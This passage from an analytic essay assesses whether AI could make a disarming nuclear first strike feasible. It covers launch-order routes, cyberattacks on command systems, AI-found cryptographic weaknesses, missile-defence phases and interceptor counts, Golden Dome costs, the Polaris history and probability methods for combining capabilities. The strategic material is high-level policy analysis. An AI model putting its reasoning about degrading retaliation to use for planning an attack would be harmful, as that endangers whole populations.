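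Retaliation after the attack is much harder to prevent, because the state needs only one working route between someone with authority and a crew with missiles. Suppose there are five independent routes and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of cutting each. Its chance of cutting all five is only 59 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would require a 99 percent chance of cutting each route.

Real command systems can send a launch order by many routes. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that more than 100 of the American command systems belong to the Air Force alone. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that even killing much of the line of succession and shutting down the internet would not stop an order sent through hardened satellites or from a flying command post.

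A state can also arrange for launch authority to outlast its leaders. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Britain's sealed letters serve a similar purpose. According to Pimpale, the Soviet system Perimetr passes launch authority to officers in a bunker, and Soviet planners rejected full automation because it might start a war by accident. All these arrangements take effect when normal communication fails, so an attacker that cut communications might trigger the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

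A delay could still help the attacker, depending on which weapons it has yet to destroy. Against silos, the delay only has to last until the attacker's warheads land. Twenty minutes could be enough to stop the invented defender from launching its silo missiles in time, which would spare the attacker about 29 warheads. The delay would have to last longer against mobile launchers, which might take hours or days to find, and submarines, which could take months.

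Pimpale expects a handover to backup leaders to take at least tens of minutes, and the *Second Strike* essay expects an attack on the leadership to suppress decisions for minutes or hours. Either delay would be long enough to deal with silos, but probably not with submarines.

The benefit of delaying a launch order also depends on the rival's policy. A US National Security Council official said in 1997 that the United States would confirm nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating, and Pimpale thinks this is probably still the policy. If so, the United States would not launch its silo missiles before then, and delaying its leaders would do little to help an attacker destroy those missiles. Russia's 2024 policy allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable information that a massive air and space attack is crossing its border, so a delay might matter more there.

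### Breaking codes

Pimpale thinks AI would help an attacker most directly with cyberattacks on command systems, because the work is almost entirely software and intelligence. He also thinks success is hardest to guarantee there, and warns that a rival that noticed an intrusion might raise its alert level.

Results from 2026 support the first part of that judgement. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic that July, reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. It was meant to resist future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with 128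 bits of strength, that would cut the work of breaking it from about 10³⁸ steps to about 10¹⁹. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

This was a striking research result, but nobody had put HAWK into service. A similar discovery could help disarm a state only if the state's nuclear command system relied on the broken scheme and the attacker had access to that system. Even then, breaking a signature scheme might let someone forge a message, which is different from stopping genuine orders on every route. The discovery would meet only one of several requirements, and AI had not supplied the others.

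Anthropic and OpenAI have since found further weaknesses and reported them to the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. A government that learns of a weakness early can use the time to replace its own codes as well as to exploit a rival's.

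AI can also help the owner of a system find its flaws before an attacker does. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. The owner of a command system has its source code and years to test it, while an attacker may have neither. But a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify, and old military equipment may be hard to update. Even so, cyberattacks look more useful for causing delay and confusion alongside a strike than for preventing retaliation on their own.

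### Three chances to hit a missile

The other way to deal with surviving weapons is to intercept them. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, examines whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten launched in quick succession. It divides a missile's flight into three phases.

| Phase | How long it lasts | Advantage for the interceptor | Main difficulty |
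|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3–5 minutes | The missile is bright and still carries its warheads | Reaching it in time |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20–30 minutes | There may be time for several attempts | Telling warheads from decoys |
| Terminal, falling through the air | Less than a minute | Air resistance separates out light decoys | Each battery protects only a small area |

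During the boost phase, one hit can stop every warhead on the missile. But an interceptor on land, at sea or on an aircraft typically has to start within about 500 km of where it will hit the missile. Lamb and colleagues modelled a solid-fuel Hwasong-18 flying from north-central North Korea towards Boston. An interceptor would have to hit it within 145 seconds of the missile's launch, and they found no safe and politically realistic position from which to do this, even with an interceptor travelling at 5 km per second. Missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China would be even harder to reach, so proposals for stopping them in the boost phase usually put the interceptors in orbit.

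The current American defence intercepts missiles in midcourse. Lamb and colleagues confirm Pimpale's figure of 44 interceptors, with 40 in Alaska and four in California. His 55 percent chance of a hit matches their count of 11 successes in 20 tests since 1999. But the tests were easier than a war would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and planners timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly. When the tests included decoys, these were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and the interceptor's software was programmed to use the difference. Older and newer interceptors also have different records, so 55 percent is a poor forecast for a real attack.

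Decoys are the hardest problem because space has no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The launching state can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. The defence would fire four or five interceptors at each suspicious object, so 44 interceptors could engage 11 objects at most. A single missile that released one warhead and ten convincing balloons could use up all of them.

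Firing several interceptors at one object helps only if they miss for different reasons. If they all homed in on the same decoy balloon, the warhead would get through no matter how reliable they were.

AI could improve the software that chooses a target. Pimpale points out that the kill vehicles on present interceptors, the parts that collide with the warhead, date from the 1990s, and that engineers can test new ones much more cheaply than whole rockets. But a kill vehicle sees each object only as a point of light until a few seconds before impact. If a decoy balloon and the warhead look the same to every sensor, better software cannot tell them apart, though a new measurement might. Pimpale describes a laser that would burn a thin layer off each object, pushing a light decoy slightly off course while barely moving a warhead. AI might speed up work on that laser, but the defence would still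 need to build it and put it where it could reach the objects in time.

The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds of flight. The American Sprint missile, designed in the 1960s for this phase, reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. Even so, a large city might have needed several batteries. The United States eventually deployed Sprint at one site in North Dakota to protect missile silos, where a few warheads getting through was more acceptable than in a city. The site became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to end its funding the same year.

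Intercepting missiles in several phases of flight would improve the odds. Three layers that each stopped 60 percent of the warheads reaching them would together stop about 94 percent, if their failures were unrelated. But Lamb and colleagues warn that a hit during boost could leave an intact warhead tumbling among debris, making it harder to identify in midcourse.

Shorter-range defences have done better, but not well enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, and Lamb and colleagues estimate that the defences stopped 60 to 80 percent of those that did not fail on their own. At that rate, 9 to 18 of the 44 warheads that survived the strike on the invented defender would arrive. Intercontinental warheads also travel more than twice as fast as the Iranian missiles did.

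Lamb and colleagues conclude that American defences against intercontinental missiles have little capability and will probably remain that way for 15 years, even against North Korea. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the study's first edition. The Pentagon's testing office says the midcourse system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. This is compatible with the study's conclusion, which assumes better countermeasures. The study's assumption is the right one for a disarming strike, because Russia and China have worked on countermeasures for decades.

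### Why most interceptors in orbit are out of position

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half while the planet turns beneath it, so one that is over North Korea now will soon be over an ocean. The defence needs enough interceptors that another is always moving into its place.

The number of orbiting interceptors needed depends on how far each one can travel in time to hit the missile. Against the Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuel missile whose engines burn for 289 seconds, Lamb and colleagues assume that an interceptor could start 65 seconds after the missile's launch and reach about 1,000 km, so it could cover a circle of about 3 million km². The Earth's surface is 510 million km², so covering it would take more than 160 interceptors even if the circles fitted together perfectly. Real orbits crowd together in some places and leave gaps in others, and the study's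 minimum is 400.

The Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, which leaves much less time to intercept it. Halving an interceptor's reach cuts the area it can cover to a quarter, so four times as many interceptors are needed. The table gives the study's estimates.

| Missiles launched almost together | Interceptors in orbit, if they fire automatically | If people have 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
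| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The *Second Strike* essay gives 1,600 as the number of interceptors needed to "reliably destroy" one Hwasong-18. In the study, 1,600 is enough only to have one interceptor within reach of the missile. If that interceptor had a 55 percent chance of a hit, the missile would escape almost half the time. Having four within reach would raise the chance of stopping it to 96 percent if their misses were independent, but would take about 6,400 in orbit. These figures favour the defence because they leave out Alaska and the northern parts of the mainland United States.

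Other estimates are similar in size. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) cites a calculation by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute that about 1,900 orbiting interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth. The US Congressional Budget Office calculated that engaging ten missiles launched at almost the same time would take 7,800 interceptors, which is between the study's figures for the two kinds of missile.

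The last column of the table suggests that AI could make a real difference by removing a 30-second decision, which would more than halve the number of interceptors needed against the Hwasong-18. But software would then fire weapons into or above another country without a person checking whether the launch was real. Lamb and colleagues also think machine learning might help the defence work out a missile's path sooner, though nobody has measured by how much.

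### Could AI make 100,000 interceptors affordable?

Pimpale proposes a constellation of about 100,000 orbiting interceptors to stop missiles from a submarine that the first strike missed. He assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, the size of a network that American planners proposed in the 1980s, and multiplies by ten for a salvo of ten. He does not derive the figure from the missile's burn time.

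By Lamb and colleagues' method, 100,000 interceptors are more than Pimpale needs. If people had 30 seconds to decide, about 28 of them would be within reach of a missile like the Hwasong-18. Pimpale assumes that a submarine fires about one missile a minute, and Lamb and colleagues find that fresh interceptors move into place about every 200 seconds. The same 28 interceptors would therefore have to stop only about four missiles, which leaves seven for each. Even if each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success, seven per missile would stop more than 99 percent of the missiles, provided the misses were independent.

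This result might not hold if a submarine fired faster or its missiles burned for less time. The study also uses orbits that reach only 45 degrees north and south, while Russian submarines can launch from Arctic waters at around 70 degrees. Covering those waters would require different orbits and probably more interceptors.

The cost estimate is less convincing than the estimate of how many interceptors are needed. Pimpale estimates $20 billion, half for building the interceptors and half for launching them. This assumes that each weighs a tonne, that launch costs fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100, and that AI helps cut the cost of an interceptor to about $100,000, a figure he describes as a guess. At today's launch price, putting them in orbit would cost $160 billion. Interceptors in the 1980s programme were expected to cost about $0.9–1.5 million each in today's money, and building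 them at that price would add another $90–150 billion.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate is higher still, by a wide margin. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* reports it as more than $700 billion for the orbital layer, or about $90 million for each of the 7,800 satellites. Pimpale estimates $200,000 each, including launch. Part of the gap probably reflects replacements, since satellites in low orbits do not last 20 years and his total includes none. But even if the Congressional Budget Office's figure paid for four generations of satellites, each satellite would cost more than 100 times his estimate.

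Pimpale also expects AI to cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. Each interceptor currently sits in its own silo, which costs about $21 million, mostly for materials and manual work that AI would do little to speed up. The total cost per interceptor would therefore fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. He suggests grouping interceptors together to avoid needing a silo for each. Interceptor costs are currently rising, however. Lamb and colleagues report that 31 of the next American interceptors will cost $18 billion, including development and upkeep, or more than half a billion dollars each.

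### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The United States has had a similar argument before. In 1983, President Reagan announced a research programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, to find a defence against Soviet missiles. Its most ambitious proposals were for lasers and particle beams, which would cross thousands of kilometres almost instantly and so could reach a missile before its engines stopped.

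In 1987, an American Physical Society panel led by Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel published *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, which compared what each technology had achieved with what a missile defence would need.

| Technology | Improvement still needed in 1987 |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | At least 100 times the power, with a good beam |
| Atomic iodine laser | At least 100,000 times the power |
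| Excimer laser | At least 10,000 times the energy in each pulse |
| Neutral particle beam | About 100 times the voltage and the share of time in operation |

In a requirement tree, the four rows would meet at an OR gate, because one effective beam weapon might have been enough. Each row would have an AND gate below it. A laser, for example, needed enough power, a tight beam, mirrors that could withstand that power, very accurate aiming, an energy supply in orbit, and a way to survive attack.

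A laser weapon needs a tight beam as well as high power. A beam that spreads ten times as wide covers 100 times the area, so it needs 100 times the power to heat each part of the target as quickly. Pimpale notes that chemical lasers had reached a megawatt by the late 1970s, but that figure alone was not enough to judge how close they were to being weapons. The panel therefore measured power and beam quality together. It concluded that even under the best conditions, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn enough to decide whether such weapons could work.

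The programme gradually reduced the role of beam weapons to identifying decoys and turned to small orbiting interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles. The government scaled those plans back after the Cold War and cancelled them in 1993. The panel had been right that no beam weapon was close, but its figures described the technology of 1987 and did not set a permanent limit. An analyst assessing AI can use the same method by recording how far each part falls short, then asking which gaps faster research could close. For several of these lasers, engineers had to design a better device and also build and test much larger ones.

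### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump revived the idea of a national missile defence with an order that became Golden Dome. The order called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including by Russia and China, but the plan that has emerged is narrower. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said in September that the first stage would link existing systems by 2028. This stage would defend against an attack by a state such as North Korea or a surprise strike on America's leaders, and would mainly protect America's ability to retaliate. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new sensors and directed-energy weapons, the type of technology that the 1987 panel examined.

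Guetlein puts Golden Dome's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system matching the original order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with orbiting interceptors making up about 70 percent of the acquisition cost. The two figures are for different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design. As of April, Congress had provided about $22.9 billion, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Trump asked for another $18 billion, but the Republican leader in the Senate indicated in September that this was unlikely to pass.

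The orbiting interceptors are at an early stage. The Space Force hired 12 companies to develop prototypes, and Guetlein announced in August that all 12 had passed ground tests. But in early December, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped five companies from parts of the competition. According to The Insider, three of them, including SpaceX, were removed from the work on control software because of weak results in the first round. This is consistent with Guetlein's announcement if passing the ground tests did not guarantee a place in the next round. Flight tests begin in 2027, when companies will have to show that they can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space.

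Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) quotes Guetlein telling Congress that the technology exists, but nobody yet knows whether the United States can build it at scale for an acceptable price. Pimpale similarly argues that cost has been the main obstacle. Both seem too confident about the technology, since the decoy problem remains unsolved.

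The budget office found that a full attack from Russia or China would overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system. This does not settle whether such a system could support a first strike, because an attacker that had already destroyed most of its rival's weapons would face far fewer missiles. But the system's orbital layer could engage only ten missiles launched almost together, while one Chinese submarine carries 12 and one American submarine carries 20. If even one submarine survived, it could launch more missiles than that layer was built to stop, unless its crew fired slowly enough for fresh interceptors to move into place.

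## How likely is it that all the capabilities arrive?

Suppose an attacker needs five capabilities by 2040: tracking submarines, tracking mobile launchers, beating launch on warning, destroying silos reliably and intercepting a few dozen warheads. In this invented example, an analyst studies each one separately and gives the attacker a 30 percent chance of fielding it in time. The chance that the attacker gets all five could be anything from zero to 30 percent, depending on how the analyst combines the estimates.

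### Multiplication and what it assumes

The simplest method is to multiply:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243

That is 0.24 percent, or about one chance in 400. A government that accepted this figure would have little reason to worry.

The calculation is valid only if the five capabilities are independent, meaning that learning more about some of them would not change the estimates for the rest. If the attacker put a working submarine-tracking system into service in 2035, the analyst would still have to estimate a 30 percent chance that the attacker could track mobile launchers. Few analysts would keep that estimate without asking how the attacker had managed to track submarines. If the answer was cheap satellites designed by AI, they would raise it.

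A more general rule holds whether or not the capabilities are independent:

chance of all = chance of A × chance of B if A arrives × chance of C if A and B arrive, and so on

### Limits that need no assumption

An analyst who has no idea how the capabilities are related can still put limits on the answer. George Boole's work on logic implied these limits in 1854, and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935. They are now called the Fréchet bounds:

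highest possible chance of all = the smallest individual chance

lowest possible chance of all = sum of the individual chances − (number of capabilities − 1), or zero if that is negative

If five capabilities each have a 30 percent chance of arriving, the chance that all five arrive is between zero and 30 percent. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each capability arrives in 30. The chance is 30 percent if all five arrive in the same 30 futures, and zero if no future contains all five.

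The lower bound on the chance that all five capabilities arrive is useful only when each one is likely. If each had a 90 percent chance, each would be missing from ten out of 100 possible futures. At most 50 futures would then lack at least one capability, so the chance of getting all five would be at least 50 percent. If the capabilities were independent, the chance would be 59 percent.

A range from zero to 30 percent is too wide to plan around, but the upper bound is useful because the least likely essential capability limits the chance of getting all five. If physical limits hold submarine tracking to a 2 percent chance, and the attacker cannot do without it, the chance of all five cannot exceed 2 percent, however strongly AI links the other four. If a powerful missile defence could replace submarine tracking and had a 5 percent chance of arriving, the limit would rise to 7 percent, because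 the chance of getting at least one of two things cannot exceed the sum of their chances.

### Common causes

Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. If two pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are unrelated, both should fail once in a million attempts. But a shared design flaw, a careless maintenance crew, or a flood in the room that houses both pumps can make a joint failure more likely than that.

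The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share of each part's failures, called beta, comes from a common cause. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the model assumes this cause makes every part in the group fail at once. With a beta of 5 percent, both pumps would fail together about once in 20,000 attempts, 50 times as often as if their failures were independent.

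In a requirement tree for a disarming strike, a common cause would give the attacker several capabilities at once. Suppose each of five capabilities has a 30 percent chance of arriving, and a tenth of that chance comes from a single breakthrough that would deliver all five. The chance of getting all five would be about 3.2 percent, with 3 percent from the breakthrough and the rest from five separate successes. Although the breakthrough is unlikely, this is 13 times what the chance would be if the capabilities were independent.

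The assumption that a common cause affects either every part or none fits a flood better than it fits AI, which might make satellites cheap without making submarines any easier to track. More complex engineering models let a common cause affect only some parts. Engineers can estimate the extra parameters these models need from records of failures at nuclear power plants, but nobody has a similar record for disarming capabilities.

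### The five capabilities with a shared factor

In a shared-factor model, the common cause raises the chance of each capability without guaranteeing any of them. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI becomes very good at research, and that each capability then has an 80 percent chance. For each to keep its overall chance of 30 percent, its chance without very strong AI research must be about 8.6 percent:

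0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.086 = 0.30

Suppose also that the capabilities are independent once the analyst knows whether AI research is very strong. The chance of all five is then:

0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7 × 0.086⁵ = 0.098

The chance that all the capabilities arrive is 9.8 percent, about 40 times what it would be if they arrived independently, even though the chance of each capability has not changed. The table shows the chance that the attacker fields each number of capabilities.

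| Capabilities fielded | If independent | With the shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 45% |
| 1 | 36% | 21% |
| 2 | 31% | 5% |
| 3 | 13% | 7% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 12% |
| All 5 | 0.24% | 9.8% |

The attacker gets an average of 1.5 capabilities in both columns. The shared factor makes it much more likely that the attacker gets all of them, but also that it gets none. Almost all of the 9.8 percent comes from futures with very strong AI research, so a defender could learn more by watching for signs of such research than by following progress on any one sensor.

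The result depends heavily on the 80 percent figure. If very strong AI research raised each capability's chance only to 60 percent, and the overall chances stayed at 30 percent, the chance of all five would be 2.3 percent. If it raised each capability's chance to 95 percent, the chance of all five would be 23 percent.

The chance of all five capabilities arriving also depends on whether AI research helps with each one. If it does nothing for submarine tracking, whose chance stays at 30 percent, the chance of all five falls from 9.8 to 3.7 percent. If it also does nothing for missile defence, the chance of all five falls to 1.4 percent.

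A more general tool, called a copula, combines individual probabilities into a joint one without changing them. In a simple version of the widely used Gaussian copula, each capability gets a score drawn from a bell curve. Part of the score is common to all five capabilities, and the rest is specific to each one. A capability arrives if its score is in the top 30 percent. If the common part accounts for half of the variation in the scores, the chance that all five arrive is about 5.5 percent.

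The choice of formula matters less than the strength of the dependence. In the shared-factor example, any two capabilities have about a 20 percent chance of both arriving. A Gaussian copula adjusted to match that gives about an 11 percent chance that all five arrive, close to the shared-factor model's 9.8 percent. The shared-factor model is easier to discuss with specialists. A satellite engineer can say how much very strong AI research would help to build a radar constellation, but may have no useful opinion about whether a correlation should be 0.5 or 0.7.

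### Do AI's abilities rise together?

The best evidence for a shared factor comes from AI models. Pruet and colleagues observe that mathematics, coding, writing and other abilities tend to improve markedly at the same time. They write that if this continues, whoever first reaches one important threshold will be the first to reach many. Pimpale also finds that stronger models tend to improve in many fields at once, although their abilities are still uneven.

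Almost every branch of the requirement tree also depends on engineering that AI could speed up. Pimpale expects AI to take over much of the programming, electronic design and project management, and perhaps mechanical design. He also expects AI to speed up its own development, which could further improve all its abilities.

But mathematics, coding and writing are all desk work, and models that improve at all three together may not improve at the same pace in designing a quiet propeller. Pruet and colleagues discuss the possibility of "spiky AI", which would be extraordinary in narrow fields, and give cybersecurity as an example of rapid progress. An attacker with that kind of AI might be able to break into a rival's command system long before it could find the rival's submarines.

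Pimpale considers automated mechanical design more speculative than automated programming, because current models often make mistakes about physical objects. He blames a lack of training data, since people rarely write down everyday physical reasoning, and expects AI companies to pay for such data if the ability becomes valuable. If he is right, models could quickly improve at reasoning about physical objects.

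Experts also disagree about how much AI will speed up science, if at all. Pruet and colleagues quote the chief executive of Microsoft, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They contrast this with the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science down, because researchers may keep a flawed theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it. Both could be right in different fields, in which case the attacker's capabilities would be less closely linked than the progress of AI models suggests.

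Even unlimited AI could not do all the work. Pimpale acknowledges that research would eventually advance only as fast as people could run experiments. An interceptor programme has to wait for flight tests and a sonar programme for sea trials, so general improvements in AI would help them less than they would help a programme that is mostly software. Faster research also would not remove physical limits, such as cloud cover and the weakening of magnetic signals with the cube of distance, and a way around one limit would not get the attacker past the others.

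The shared factor is therefore probably real, but stronger for research capabilities than for fielded ones. Multiplying the five chances as if they were independent would almost certainly give too low an answer. But giving every capability an 80 percent chance under very strong AI would mean assuming that manufacturing, testing and ocean conditions are only minor obstacles.

### How long chains and good stories mislead

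Suppose an analyst splits a forecast into ten steps and, to be cautious, gives no step a probability above 70 percent. The overall probability then cannot be higher than 2.8 percent. With five steps the limit is 17 percent, so the result depends partly on how finely the analyst divided the problem. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The essay *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that such forecasts persuade people because middling probabilities sound reasonable, so readers accept each step without noticing that small underestimates have multiplied into a large one.

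An analyst can check an estimate by splitting one step in two and seeing whether the total changes. If "track submarines" has a 30 percent chance and the analyst divides it into building the sensors and building the drones, the two new chances must still multiply to 30 percent. They could be about 55 percent each. Giving each part 30 percent would cut the chance of the whole step to 9 percent just because the analyst described it in more detail.

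Conditional questions are harder to answer well because the analyst has to reason from an event they don't expect. Someone who thinks submarine tracking is unlikely, for example, must suppose that it has happened and then ask what else would probably be true. The table gives the correct answers for the shared-factor example.

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is one capability? | 30% |
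| How likely is a second, if one has arrived? | 66% |
| How likely is a third, if two have arrived? | 78% |
| How likely is a fourth, if three have arrived? | 80% |
| How likely is a fifth, if four have arrived? | 80% |

These probabilities multiply to 9.8 percent. The largest jump comes after the first capability, because its arrival raises the chance that AI research is very strong from 30 to 80 percent. An analyst who kept answering 30 percent would ignore that evidence. Asking the questions in a different order is another good check, since the product should be the same.

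A low answer can still be correct, because some threats require many things to go right. If the attacker needs five capabilities, and each has a 50 percent chance of arriving given that the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is valid as long as each one is correct.

The opposite error is to find a story more believable because it is detailed. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

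A scenario for a disarming strike can have the same effect. Each added detail makes the scenario less likely, yet an account in which AI discovers a new superconductor, a navy fills the Pacific with magnetic sensors and a crisis over Taiwan provides the motive may sound more convincing than the bare statement that submarines become easy to find. The analyst should first estimate the probability of the outcome, then treat the story as only one way of reaching it.

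Looking for other ways to reach the outcome also reveals steps that the attacker could skip, which corrects a chain that puts the chance of success too low. Suppose a strong missile defence could replace submarine tracking in the five-part requirement, and that it has the same chances as the other capabilities with and without very strong AI research. The attacker then has two sets of capabilities that would each be enough, and each set has a 9.8 percent chance of arriving in full.

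The probability that the attacker has at least one of the two sets is 11.8 percent. Adding the two probabilities would give nearly 20 percent, because it would count the futures in which the attacker has both sets twice. The increase from including the second set is small because both sets need the same four other capabilities, and because very strong AI research would probably have led to submarine tracking anyway.

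A long list of alternative routes can exaggerate a threat as badly as a long chain of required steps can understate it. Ten independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. If all ten depended on the same discovery and failed without it, the chance could be as low as 10 percent.

### Why the parts of Polaris arrived together

In the Polaris programme, several difficult advances arrived within a few years. Its goal was a nuclear missile that a submarine could fire from underwater at a target more than 1,000 miles away. According to the publisher's summary of Sapolsky's *The Polaris System Development* (1972), many people thought this was unachievable when the US Navy first proposed it. The navy got approval in December 1956, and the first submarine left on patrol with 16 missiles in November 1960.

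Robert Wertheim led the team that worked out what the Fleet Ballistic Missile (FBM) would have to carry. He recalls in *The Development and Evolution of the FBM System* that the programme needed breakthroughs in several areas, including a much smaller warhead, a powerful solid fuel, underwater launch, and navigation and guidance accurate enough for a moving submarine. If four such advances were independent and each had a 30 percent chance, the chance of getting all four would have been less than 1 percent.

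That calculation would have been badly wrong by December 1956, because the navy did not choose its design until two of the hardest parts looked achievable. It had earlier planned a solid-fuel missile of about 80 tons, so large that a submarine could carry only four. Watson describes in *The Strategic Missile Submarine Force and APL's Role in Its Development* how a company showed in January 1956 that adding large amounts of powdered aluminium made solid fuel much more powerful. That summer, the physicist Edward Teller predicted that much lighter warheads would be available within a few years, and a government study confirmed his estimate in September. Wertheim's team could then cut the payload from 3,500 pounds to less than 850, and the planned missile shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and weight.

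A state seeking a disarming capability could do the same. It could wait until AI had brought several of the five unlikely capabilities within reach, then design the rest of its force around the ones that worked, instead of committing to all five in advance. An estimate that looked reasonable before then could go out of date within months.

The parts of Polaris also shared strong political support. The navy put one new office in charge of the whole system, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the navy's most senior officer, promised the office's director whatever money and people he needed. The US government accelerated the programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Sputnik also led to a possible solution, which nobody had planned for, to one of the programme's greatest technical problems. While studying the satellite's radio signals, a scientist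 at Johns Hopkins University realised that submarines could use satellites to find their position.

The same support made other programmes less likely to succeed. Watson reports that the cost of speeding up Polaris led the navy to cancel a jet seaplane and two other missiles. If a state tried to build all five disarming capabilities at once, they might compete for engineers, factories and rocket launches. This competition would make the capabilities less likely to arrive together and could offset some of the effect of a shared advance in AI.

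Polaris engineers also worked on alternative designs in parallel. If each of five parts has a 60 percent chance of working with one design, the chance that all five work is about 8 percent. A second design for each part, with the same odds, raises the chance for each part to 84 percent and the chance for all five to 42 percent, provided the designs fail for unrelated reasons. The navy began production before it had finished testing, which was risky because only five of the first 17 test flights went as planned. Wertheim thinks the government would probably have cancelled the programme under later rules.

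The programme became famous for its planning method, PERT, but Sapolsky argues that PERT did as much to keep outsiders from interfering as to manage the work. James Hasik's article for the Atlantic Council, *For Faster R&D, Restore Rivalry and Realism*, draws on Sapolsky's book and emphasises three other causes of the programme's success: fear of the Soviet Union, rivalry with the army and air force, and modest goals. The first Polaris carried one warhead about 1,000 nautical miles and had an aiming error of three miles. Hasik thinks Polaris's reputation as a technical miracle is exaggerated.

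Wertheim's account supports the point about modest goals. To meet the earlier date, the navy accepted a first missile that was less reliable, had a shorter range and carried a less powerful warhead than planned. It made up the shortfall with a second version 18 months later. It also saved time by taking an attack submarine already under construction, cutting it in half and inserting a section for the missiles.

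Some parts of Polaris were less ready than the date of its first patrol suggests. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, a submarine did not test the complete system, from underwater launch to nuclear explosion, until May 1962. *Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) lists the early Polaris warhead among 15 American designs that needed further nuclear tests after they entered service. The warhead's problems included corrosion of the nuclear material. The report was an argument against tighter limits on testing from a laboratory that designed warheads, so the laboratory had a reason to stress such problems. But an attacker might discover problems of this kind only after it believed that all its capabilities were in place.

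Polaris cannot show how often such programmes succeed. Hasik warns that studying only the biggest success teaches little about why others failed. He points to two ambitious American programmes, Future Combat Systems and the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, that cost billions of dollars and produced only prototypes.

The navy could also tolerate more error than an attacker could. An unreliable missile with a three-mile aiming error could still threaten a city, so Polaris could deter the Soviet Union before it met all its original goals. An attacker that made the same compromises in a disarming strike would leave silos intact and submarines able to fire.

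## How much could AI shorten the time to a complete system?

A disarming capability is ready only when its slowest part is ready. Suppose an attacker needs five parts, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being ready within ten years. The chance that all five will be ready by then is about 3 percent (0.5⁵). For a 50 percent chance of having all five, each part would need about an 87 percent chance.

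A forecast for a typical part is too early for the whole system, because the attacker has to wait for the last part. Suppose the date for each of five parts independently follows a bell curve centred on ten years from now, with about two-thirds of outcomes within three years either side. The attacker would then have a 50% chance of having all five within 13.4 years. The wait would be shorter if progress in AI tended to make all the parts early or late together.

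### From research to a force in service

After the research, each part still needs testing, production and deployment. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. The table shows an invented programme, with times in years.

| Part | Research and design | Testing | Production and deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine tracking | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
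| Missile defence | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Fast, accurate missiles | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Tracking of mobile launchers | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The attacker works on all four parts at once, then spends two years connecting them and training the crews, so the whole programme takes 17 years. If AI made all the research and design ten times as fast, submarine tracking would take 9.6 years and the whole programme 11.6, about a third less time.

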